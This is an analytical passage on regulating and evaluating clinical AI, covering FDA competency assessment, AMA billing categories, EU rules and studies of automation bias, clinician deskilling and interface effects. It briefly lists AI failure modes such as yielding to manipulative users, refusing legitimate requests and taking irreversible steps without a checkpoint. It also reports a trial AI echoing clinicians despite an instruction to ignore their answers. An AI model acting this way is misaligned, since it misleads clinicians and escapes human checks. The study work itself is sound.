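|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within scope, expressing uncertainty | False reassurance, giving in to a manipulative user, refusing a legitimate request |
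| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | Settling on a diagnosis too early, ignoring poor kidney function in a dose, encouraging automation bias |
| Generalizability | Reliability, and performance in different groups of patients | A different answer to a reworded question, worse results with some accents |
| Agentic skills, only for software that plans and carries out several steps | Planning, using other software, stopping for a human | Missing another program's error, taking an irreversible step without a checkpoint |

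The maker would set the scoring rules and pass marks in advance. Whoever judges the answers, whether human experts or a language model, would have to be independent of both the maker and the developer of the underlying model.

Most of these elements are general qualities, closer to what ten Cate and Taylor call competencies than to the tasks in a competency claim. A device could do well on all of them and still lack the evidence for a particular task.

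Clinical confirmation is specific to the device's task. Innolitics describes five methods, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure: running the device on past patients' data, running it silently in a live clinic, testing it on actors, having clinicians judge its work on real cases, and carrying out a prospective study. The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study.

One open question about confirmation is what to measure. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the FDA notes that it may be the human and the AI together, depending on the intended use. Measuring them together would suit augmentation but not automation.

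The FDA also asks what the device should be compared with. It could be compared with a typical clinician or a panel of clinicians, or with the care the patient would otherwise get, which might be a specialist in three months or nobody at all. The choice could decide whether a product passes. Software that interprets skin photographs slightly worse than a dermatologist would fail a comparison with dermatologists, but it might easily pass a comparison with the care available in a region that has none. That second result would not apply to a city hospital where dermatologists are available.

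### Monitoring in exchange for uncertainty

After a device reaches the market, its maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for a decline in performance. Repeating the benchmarks would help with a problem the Utah contracts do not resolve, in which an updated model gets credit for the previous version's record. The update may come from the company that supplies the underlying model, and the FDA asks how device makers should detect such updates.

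The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if its maker promises more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The change would also save its clients money before they have any revenue.

Whether the exchange is sensible depends on the function. A mistake found a month later is tolerable in advice about poison ivy, but not in stroke treatment, where the patients harmed in the meantime cannot get their health back. Reviews of samples can also miss rare errors for a long time, as they could in Utah. The FDA might never make the exchange anyway. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency's device centre has offered a similar one in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to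 use it.

### Several functions in one configured device

The discussion paper rates risk by function, but its competency assessment covers the final device, configured as the maker intends people to use it. A chatbot with functions in four parts of the grid would get one assessment as a single device.

This tension is smaller than it first appears, because the FDA contrasts the final device with the general-purpose model underneath it, not with the device's separate functions. A model that does well on medical questions may behave differently once a company adds its own instructions, documents and safety filters, so it makes sense to test the finished product. Testers can still score each function separately.

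The amount of evidence should be proportionate to the device's risk, and a device with several functions has several risks. If the riskiest function set the standard for everything, a maker would have to test appointment reminders as rigorously as insulin advice, or sell them as separate products. A single pooled score would be worse. On a benchmark with 900 routine questions and 100 emergencies, a chatbot that handled 99% of the routine questions and 79% of the emergencies correctly would score 97% overall while mishandling more than one in five emergencies.

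Separate pass marks for each function would solve that problem but would not be enough on their own. A chatbot might explain heart rhythms well and refuse direct requests for dosing advice, yet give that advice after a long and friendly conversation. Only a test of the whole device would reveal that. The best arrangement is probably to set a pass mark for each function according to its place on the grid, and also to test conversations that cross from one function into another.

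Makers would first have to state what each function is supposed to do. Lenz observes that the paper discusses pass marks but not how to write the design requirements they depend on, and says this question arguably should have come first. A competency claim for each function could fill that gap.

Another approach is to keep the generative part of a product out of its decisions. According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared a product called UpDoc in December 2025 that works this way. A language model talks to the patient, while a fixed protocol determines what the patient should do.

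The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, writes that the FDA does not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, and MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The disagreement may arise because UpDoc contains a language model that does not make the medical decision. Whether it counts as a generative AI device then depends on whether the definition requires the model to make that decision.

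### The response to the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. They came from patients, care providers and device companies, writes Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. That is reasonable for the underlying model, because a hospital cannot see how it is trained or updated. It is less convincing for how a hospital uses the device, because the maker cannot know, for example, that the hospital has cut the time for reviewing each output from five minutes to one.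 The FDA has asked how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others. The answer could reasonably differ between a function that a clinician reviews and one that runs without review.

The most detailed business response is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a letter dated 19 October. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and model developers, supports the two axes but does not want the grid to become a new system of device classes. It wants the FDA to decide whether each function is a device before rating its risk. It also worries that, if the grid has sharp boundaries, a small difference in wording could cause a large difference in cost, and companies would design around the boundary instead of the risk.

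The Chamber objects to treating a function as riskier simply because a patient uses it. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that tells the patient to change a medicine now. The example is fair, but the first tool is safer because a doctor sees the information before anyone acts on it. When no doctor sees it first, the FDA's concern about patients seems justified.

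The Chamber also rejects "competency" as a description of what the tests measure. It prefers to test specific tasks under defined conditions and report where a system works reliably and where it does not, without implying that the system has general, human-like ability. This position is close to that of Safavi-Naini and colleagues, who use "competency" for much the same idea.

The AMA has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation, which few of the other commenters would oppose. Groups disagreed more sharply earlier, after an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, when the device industry's lobby group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

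### Clearing a device and licensing a doctor

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical products and the states license the people who practise medicine. Software that diagnoses and prescribes by itself is a product doing a doctor's work, so both could claim authority over it. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reported, before the comment period closed, that some legal experts questioned the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and feared confusion between regulators. RAPS reported that some members of an FDA advisory panel had already doubted whether the agency should be involved at all, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine.

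FDA authorisation would make it legal to sell software that renews prescriptions for blood-pressure pills, but a state that allows only licensed people to prescribe could still forbid the software from renewing them without a clinician. That is why companies in Utah need a waiver from the state. Talk of competency and credentials adds to the confusion, because a hospital might take FDA authorisation as permission for the software to prescribe.

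The FDA has good reason to examine the software itself, because one version may run in all fifty states and state medical boards lack the staff and technical means to test it. State boards are better placed to decide which tasks require an accountable person. Under this division, the FDA would judge whether software can do a task in a given mode, and each state would decide whether to allow that mode. This process would be slow, and a company might face fifty different decisions.

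The FDA describes the resemblance to medical training as a high-level inspiration that it would adapt to device law, and the discussion paper does not propose licences for software. Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for the verification and validation that device makers already do. If so, the legal risk comes less from the tests than from implying that a device that passes them has qualified as a kind of doctor.

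### How the AMA classifies services for billing

The American Medical Association also draws a line by function, but for billing. It maintains the billing codes that American doctors use, and since 2022 those codes have come with a taxonomy of AI. The taxonomy classifies the service a patient receives and the work the machine does in it, rather than the product. Its categories are assistive, augmentative and autonomous, and the autonomous category has three levels.

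| AMA category | What the machine does | What the physician does | Closest authority mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data without analysing it | Interprets the data and reports | Augmentation |
| Augmentative | Analyses or measures the data | Interprets the results and reports | Augmentation |
| Autonomous, level I | Reaches a conclusion and offers options | Has to act before anything happens | Depends on whether the physician works through the case |
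| Autonomous, level II | Starts the diagnosis or treatment, with a chance to override it | Can step in | Between augmentation and automation |
| Autonomous, level III | Starts the treatment | Has to take the initiative to contest it | Automation |

The names are easy to misread. The "augmentative" category covers only part of augmentation, and a service can be classed as "autonomous" at level I even though a physician must act before anything happens to the patient.

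Billing codes for retinal photographs, for example, depend on who or what reads the images, even when the camera and the patient are the same. One code covers photographs that clinical staff review remotely, another covers photographs that a physician interprets remotely, and a third covers software that analyses them on the spot and issues the report. If a clinic bought autonomous software but had a physician interpret every photograph, the third code would no longer describe the service.

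Billing records could therefore show roughly which mode a clinic is using, and not just what the label permits. They would be imprecise because a physician who signs a report after a two-second glance can still bill for an interpretation. The billing categories also aren't evidence of safety, since a code records who did the work but not how well they did it.

### Europe's device classes and oversight duty

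In the European Union, the class of medical software depends mainly on the harm a bad decision could do. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if the decision could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Many older products are still moving to the regulation, with deadlines at the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others.

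Rule 11 resembles the FDA's consequence axis but has no equivalent of its activity axis. Software that advises a radiologist and software that issues the same finding alone could be in the same class. Whether the software advises or acts alone still affects certification, because a change in intended purpose needs new evidence. A separate rule does account for independence by putting devices that both diagnose and treat by themselves, such as automated external defibrillators, in Class III.

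Under European law, if different rules apply to a device's different purposes, the strictest rule sets the class for the whole device. Makers can limit the effect by dividing software into modules, since a module with no medical purpose, such as billing, stays outside the regulation. For the medical functions, this approach is cautious and simple, but the resulting class reflects only the riskiest function, so hospitals can't use it to assess the others.

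The AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if it needs certification by an outside body, which generally means Class IIa and above. The oversight duty does not yet bind the makers of these devices. As passed in 2024, the Act applies the high-risk duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. The following month it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties, including human oversight, would not apply to them directly.

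Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its results, disregard them and stop the system. It does not require them to approve every output, so a radiology department could comply while software clears normal mammograms alone, provided that someone monitors the software's performance and has the power to switch it off. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk AI, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

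The Act regulates the system as a whole, but it requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The restricted AMIE would therefore need different oversight for each of its two tasks. A physician would approve each plan, and somebody else would need to check recordings of the interviews.

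## How a stated mode changes the way clinicians think

Rules about oversight assume that people who supervise software will think about its results. Safavi-Naini and colleagues expect declaring the mode to help, because clinicians will then know whether to reason alongside the AI or check its work afterwards. They cite no experiment to support this, and very few studies seem to have tested it. Researchers have mostly varied other things, such as whether the clinician or the AI goes first and whether the AI's advice is right.

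### From the label to the missed error

The label is supposed to affect how much clinicians expect from the software, and therefore how much of each case they work through independently. That independent work would then determine which of the software's errors they catch.

Suppose software assesses a woman who arrives at the emergency room short of breath. It suggests heart failure but overlooks a clot in her lung. A doctor who reasons alongside the software examines her, notices a swollen calf, thinks of a clot and sees that the software has left it out. A doctor who checks the finished assessment an hour later reads about weight gain and fluid on the lungs, which fit heart failure. That doctor might notice a contradiction, such as a recommendation for a drug the patient is allergic to, but has little chance of noticing that a diagnosis is missing.

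Each posture can fail differently. A clinician who reasons alongside the AI may anchor on its suggestion, giving it too much weight because they saw it early. Pan and colleagues describe a fluent summary that presents several unlikely diagnoses as one coherent story, which the doctor then takes as a starting point. A clinician who supervises afterwards sees so many good results that their attention lapses, and they may not know the case well enough to take over when a result is bad.

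*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects diagnosis, recommends that clinicians form hypotheses before consulting the system and then investigate any disagreement. This works only if the clinician can judge the system's answer. Some software predicts heart failure from ECGs that look normal to cardiologists, so studying the trace may not show a cardiologist whether the prediction is right.

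A simple formula shows how much a label could achieve. Suppose a clinician reasons independently in a proportion *a* of cases and catches the AI's errors in those cases with probability *d*. In the remaining cases, the clinician only supervises and catches errors with probability *s*. The overall proportion of errors caught, which is the *c* in the formula for when review helps, is

c = ad + (1 − a)s

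If a label changes *a* by some amount, it changes *c* by that amount times (d − s). For example, if d = 0.5 and s = 0.1, a label that raises independent reasoning from 60% to 70% of cases raises the proportion of errors caught from 34% to 38%. The effect is zero if clinicians ignore the label, or if their own reasoning would not have caught the errors.

### What clinicians hear about the AI's role

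Sánchez appraises nine studies in detail, and none compares one stated role with another. An older experiment, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), comes closest to testing this. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the others, they saw a result of "normal" or "abnormal", supposedly from an AI program, but one of the researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of them wrong.

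The researchers told the radiologists in one session that they would save the AI's results, and in another that they would delete them. In the last session they said they would save the results, and the supposed AI also drew a box around anything suspicious. These are the error rates on the 12 X-rays with wrong results:

| Session | Missed cancers when the AI said "normal" (4 X-rays) | Unnecessary follow-up when the AI said "abnormal" (8 X-rays) |
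|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI results saved | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI results saved, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results caused far more errors than the instruction about saving them. The difference between saving and deleting was statistically significant for unnecessary follow-up but not for missed cancers. It was also small. The analysis covered five radiologists, so each session had 40 readings of X-rays that the AI wrongly called abnormal, and the difference of 5.5 percentage points is about two of those readings.

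The researchers excluded the sixth radiologist, who had partly seen through the cover story. This radiologist also reported not knowing about the instruction on saving or deleting, even though the experimenter had reinforced it while reading out the AI's results. If one radiologist in six can miss an instruction delivered that way, a line in a product's labelling may well have less effect.

The experiment also did not vary the mode, since the radiologist made the decision in every session. It varied whether anyone could later see that the radiologist had disagreed with the AI. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI looks legally safer when its opinion is on record. Thomas Dratsch, a radiologist in Cologne who has studied the same problem, told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that automation bias can decrease when people feel accountable for their own decisions.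 Both could be true if the effect depends on whether people expect to answer for a wrong decision, which gives them a reason to check the AI, or for overruling it, which gives them a reason to agree.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared mammogram readings in which either AI or a person read first and a second reader then reviewed the result. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when AI had read first, so second readers seem to have been more willing to overrule software than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms. The study did not compare software that advises with software that acts alone.

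Interviews fit the proposed chain but cannot confirm it. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists described AI as a "second opinion". Several said they read the X-ray and form a preliminary diagnosis before consulting the AI, then go back to the X-ray to compare. Thinking of the AI as a second opinion may make people work this way, but it is just as possible that careful radiologists work this way anyway and describe the AI accordingly.

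In a direct test, researchers would give two groups of clinicians the same software, screen and cases, some with planted errors. They would tell one group that the software advises them, and the other that it issues the report and they audit it. They would then record how much each clinician worked out before looking at the output and how many errors each one caught.

Such a test might need to be large. If the label raised the proportion of errors caught from 34% to 38%, as in the example above, the researchers would need about 2,250 readings of wrong outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Bernstein and colleagues had 60 such readings in each session.

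### Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

Changing the order of work is a more forceful way to influence posture than changing a label, because clinicians who haven't seen the AI's answer have to reason without it. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders in a trial and found a three-point advantage for letting the AI go first. The difference was not significant, but they had designed the trial to detect a 10-point gap. The results are compatible with anything from a 1.7-point advantage for the clinician going first to a 7.6-point advantage for the AI going first.

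Clinicians scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, when the AI went first. This runs against the common advice to think before looking at the AI's answer. But the AI alone did much better than clinicians alone in this trial, so its influence usually helped. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's answers, so the trial can't show which order helps clinicians catch them.

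When the AI went second, it improved clinicians' scores on those parts in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. In this group, 14 clinicians had no further conversation with the AI, but all of them still changed their answers after reading its analysis.

The order also affected the AI. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases to see whether all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list. All three did in 48% of cases when the clinician had gone first, but in only 3% when the AI had. The AI was sometimes influenced by the clinician's answer despite an explicit instruction to disregard it, so a clinician who takes its agreement as confirmation may be seeing their own opinion repeated. The obvious fix is to give the AI the case without the clinician's answer.

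Newer work has not settled which order is better. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made a diagnosis before they saw an AI agent's suggestions. They then corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong first diagnoses, depending on the physician, but sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. The study compared them with residents who used the agent while reasoning, but the groups also differed in seniority, so it cannot isolate the effect of order.

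*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested AI suggestions that arrived during the consultation. Physicians included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 75% of 140 consultations with the AI and 65% of 120 without it. This is good evidence that live suggestions can help in a simulation, but it doesn't show whether they would help more if they arrived after the physician had settled on a diagnosis.

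### Automation bias when the AI only advises

Other experiments keep the AI in an advisory role throughout and make some of its advice wrong. They can't measure the effect of a label, because the label never changes, but they do show that the advisory role by itself gives little protection against wrong advice.

The problem is older than modern AI. Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Alberdi and colleagues with older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. When the software missed a cancer, readers who used it recognised the cancer 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it.

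In 2023 Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists with a supposed AI that suggested a BI-RADS category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists gave the correct category this often:

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
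| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with bad suggestions. These figures probably overstate the harm, since the radiologists would have misread some of those mammograms anyway, and they did not also read them without suggestions for comparison. The experiment by Bernstein and colleagues is smaller but includes that comparison.

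Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations and scored 84.9%. The other half received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, the physicians scored about 28 points lower on those.

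All 44 had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it did not prevent the problem. Pan and colleagues want training to go beyond basic AI literacy and teach verification, such as checking a suggestion against physiology and guidelines. That sounds sensible, though the Pakistani course already taught some of this.

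AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study in which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham tracked the eyes of ten readers to examine what happens when readers miss an error. The readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%.

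With the AI, the readers also looked less at those cases, fixing their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. This supports the middle of the proposed chain, in which people do less of their own work when software is present. However, changes of about 5% seem too small to explain why sensitivity fell by nearly half. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and decided it was probably harmless because the AI hadn't marked it.

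On healthy cases where the AI raised a false alarm, the same readers' specificity rose from 21% without it to 39% with it. Practice may explain part of the improvement because the session with AI came second. Still, the result is the opposite of what Bernstein and colleagues found. Readers can inspect and dismiss a finding that the AI flags wrongly, but they get no such prompt when it misses a cancer.

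Clinicians are unlikely to notice such changes in themselves. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 4 of 65 radiologists said they looked less thoroughly after the AI had found no bleeding in the brain. The radiologists may be right about their own work, but nobody can feel their gaze resting on an image for 0.02 seconds less. A hospital should therefore not rely on a survey to find out whether its staff still reason independently.

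Clinicians can also rely on AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, summarises a study of 227 radiologists that Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard presented. The AI read chest X-rays better than 78% of them, but its help did not improve their accuracy on average because they gave its output too little weight. Rajpurkar calls this automation neglect. With software this accurate, a label that encouraged independent reasoning might make results worse. Whether a label should encourage more or less reliance depends on how good the software is at the task, which is another reason to declare the mode task by task.

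### What happens when the automation fails

Human-factors researchers study how people work with machines. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues looked more broadly at automation and attention in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They used the engineering model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens to rank systems by degree of automation. A system ranks higher if it automates a later function, such as choosing a decision instead of analysing information, or if it does more of the work within one function.

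As the degree of automation rose, people and machines together performed better in routine operation, and people's workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, performance was worse at higher degrees of automation. People also had poorer situation awareness, meaning they knew less about what was going on. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

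In the meta-analysis, the harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to helping select an action. The heart patch crosses that boundary when it goes from detecting an abnormal rhythm to proposing how urgent it is. The urgency rating is on the riskier side even though its declared mode is augmentation, so this boundary differs from the one between augmentation and automation.

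Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning studied professional operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. They argued that results from simpler laboratory tasks may not apply to complex work, where trained people have many sources of information and know the process well.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 that the experiment was not a proper test. In their view, it used an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance and assessed situation awareness badly. It may also have had too few participants to detect the effect. They pointed out that the operators' own ratings partly supported the effect. Their objections to the counterexample are serious but do not show that the effect exists in complex work, and they called for more research there.

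Reading hundreds of mammograms in a row is fairly similar to a laboratory task, since the reader has one image, one question and little other information. A doctor on a ward, however, can talk to the patient, ask a nurse and look at yesterday's blood results, any of which might reveal a software error. The lumberjack effect is therefore probably a bigger concern in screening than on the ward, though this is a guess based on the design of the experiments.

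Both sides studied changes in what the machine did, and neither set out to test whether people behave differently when its stated mode changes but its behavior stays the same.

### Skill over months and years

The lumberjack effect can appear within a single session. Over time, clinicians may also lose the ability to work without the AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the video as the doctor works, which is augmentation because the doctor still examines the bowel and decides what to remove. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which such software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

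In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. The 19 doctors studied had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In these examinations without AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, and that it "points to a genuine change in behavior".

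The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 10.5 points if each examination counts as independent. The true uncertainty is probably larger because the same 19 doctors performed all the examinations.

Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that once the centres had introduced AI, chance determined which examinations used it. This strengthens the design, because the doctors could not have saved the AI for difficult patients.

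But the study did not randomly assign examinations to the periods before and after AI was introduced, so anything else that changed between September 2021 and March 2022 could look like an effect of AI. Winter patients may have differed from autumn patients, or the doctors may have been busier. Data from similar centres that did not use AI over the same months would have helped to rule this out. Sánchez classes the result as a "signal", a category for findings from single studies or designs open to confounding, and treats it as a hypothesis for others to test.

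"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word, because someone who has done 2,000 colonoscopies is unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within a few months. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark suspicious areas and searched the bowel wall less carefully without it. That habit might disappear after a few weeks of working unaided, while a lost skill would need retraining. The study does not distinguish between the two. Trainees could be worse off, because someone who learns with the AI always on may never acquire the skill.

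This matters for any plan to withdraw authority from software, because a hospital that returns a task to full human control needs clinicians who can still do it well. Safavi-Naini and colleagues therefore want evaluations of clinical AI to consider whether it protects clinicians' skills.

A hospital could check this by switching the AI off for a random sample of colonoscopies and tracking how many adenomas the doctors find. It would need about 820 unaided examinations before the AI was introduced and another 820 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one. A centre that did 3,000 colonoscopies a year and left the AI off for a tenth of them would take nearly three years to collect the second group. If the AI works as well as it did in the randomised trial, some patients examined without it would go home with an adenoma that it would have found.

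## How interface and workflow change effective authority

Nobody has shown that a label by itself changes how clinicians reason. The interface and the time they have seem more likely to do so, and a hospital can change both without changing the label.

Suppose augmentation is the declared mode of software that suggests heart failure for a breathless patient. The software gains authority, with no change in its accuracy, if the interface presents the suggestion as an instruction, fills in the drug order in advance, or requires a written reason only from doctors who disagree. The same happens if the department halves the time per patient or starts to count how often each doctor agrees with the software.

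### Recommendations and flags

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested how wording affected the decisions of 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought he might turn violent. The researchers assigned the man's race and religion at random, so the same summary could describe a white man to one participant and a Black man to another.

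One group had no AI. The others saw output from a language model that was either unbiased or deliberately trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Some of these groups saw a prescriptive recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"). Others saw a descriptive flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"), or no flag if the model would have recommended medical help.

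The results for clinicians are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference:

| What clinicians saw | Calling the police for a Black man rather than a white man | Calling the police for a Muslim man rather than one of unstated religion | Calling the police when the model suggested it rather than when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
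| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

If a clinician would call the police in 30% of cases when the model doesn't suggest it, a recommendation to call (odds ratio 2.82) raises that to about 55%, while a flag (odds ratio 0.87) leaves it at about 27%. Clinicians did not follow the flag, even though it came from the same biased model as the recommendation.

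The effect on adherence is more certain than the effect on bias. With groups of this size, the difference in racial disparity between the biased recommendation and the biased flag (1.54 against 1.12) could easily be chance, but the difference in how far clinicians followed them (2.82 against 0.87) is much too large for that. Flags also seemed to reduce the influence of the unbiased model's advice, from 2.74 to 1.57, so a hospital that softened the wording of an accurate warning might lose some of its benefit.

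A newer experiment makes it hard to argue that software should always hint and never instruct. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for the next four hours in four to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Depending on their group, the AI showed them one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Everyone also did one case without AI. Five specialists had rated all the possible choices beforehand.

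| Advice | How often physicians made a top-rated choice | How often they would have if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, although no group differed significantly from unaided physicians. The single recommendation did influence decisions, since physicians picked the exact plan recommended 27% of the time, compared with 8% when they had no AI. But when the recommendation was poor, they also tended to choose a neighbouring plan, for example by accepting the fluids and changing the drugs. These neighbouring plans were far more likely to be top-rated than plans further away.

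Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation, and suggest that physicians can give the patient more attention when the recommendation is simple. One physician wrote that they spent longer on the case because the AI made it feel as if someone was judging the decision. When the AI presented a good treatment as an option to avoid, the share of physicians who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

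Two differences help reconcile the experiments. A list of treatments to avoid is still an instruction, whereas the flag described the caller and left the action open. The sepsis physicians could also accept part of the advice because they had 14 to 16 treatments to choose from, which isn't possible when choosing between an ambulance and the police. Descriptive wording is probably most useful when there are few choices and the model may be biased, but a hospital should test the wording on its own task before relying on it.

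### Displayed confidence

Clinicians may use the confidence percentage next to an output to decide how closely to check it. This is useful if the percentage is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the outputs shown with 90% confidence are right.

Suppose software shows at least 95% confidence on 800 of its 1,000 outputs, and busy reviewers examine only the other 200. The hospital has in effect automated four-fifths of the task, although it still calls the arrangement augmentation. If the confidence scores are calibrated, reviewers miss at most 40 errors in the 800 outputs they skip, which may be acceptable. If 10% of those outputs are actually wrong, reviewers miss 80 errors because the displayed confidence led them to skip those outputs.

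Language models can convey confidence without a number, through fluent, assured prose. Sánchez considers it plausible that this increases automation bias but found no study that tested it directly. Confidence doesn't always persuade people, since participants in the deception experiment described earlier wrongly rejected accusations that the model had made confidently. A confidence percentage is also little help when several outputs have similar percentages. One of the sepsis physicians found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

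### Drafts and defaults

Software can draft replies to patients' online messages for doctors to edit and send. In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch the errors in such drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics each handled 18 simulated messages with drafts attached, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 missed each faulty draft, and only one physician addressed the errors in all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

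The declared mode is augmentation, because a physician must send every message. For the faulty drafts, however, the workflow worked more like automation. The study did not have physicians answer the same messages from scratch, so some of the omissions might have happened without the drafts.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that, in live clinics, they used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports that use was low in live pilots and that clinicians nearly always had to edit drafts before sending them.

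A draft that nobody uses has no authority, so these figures are reassuring about the system as a whole. They are less informative about the drafts clinicians do use. A clinician might personalise the greeting and shorten the second paragraph but leave a wrong instruction in the third. Researchers often measure editing by edit distance, which counts how much of the text has changed. Correcting "50 mg" to "5 mg" changes only one character, so this measure can't distinguish important edits from trivial ones.

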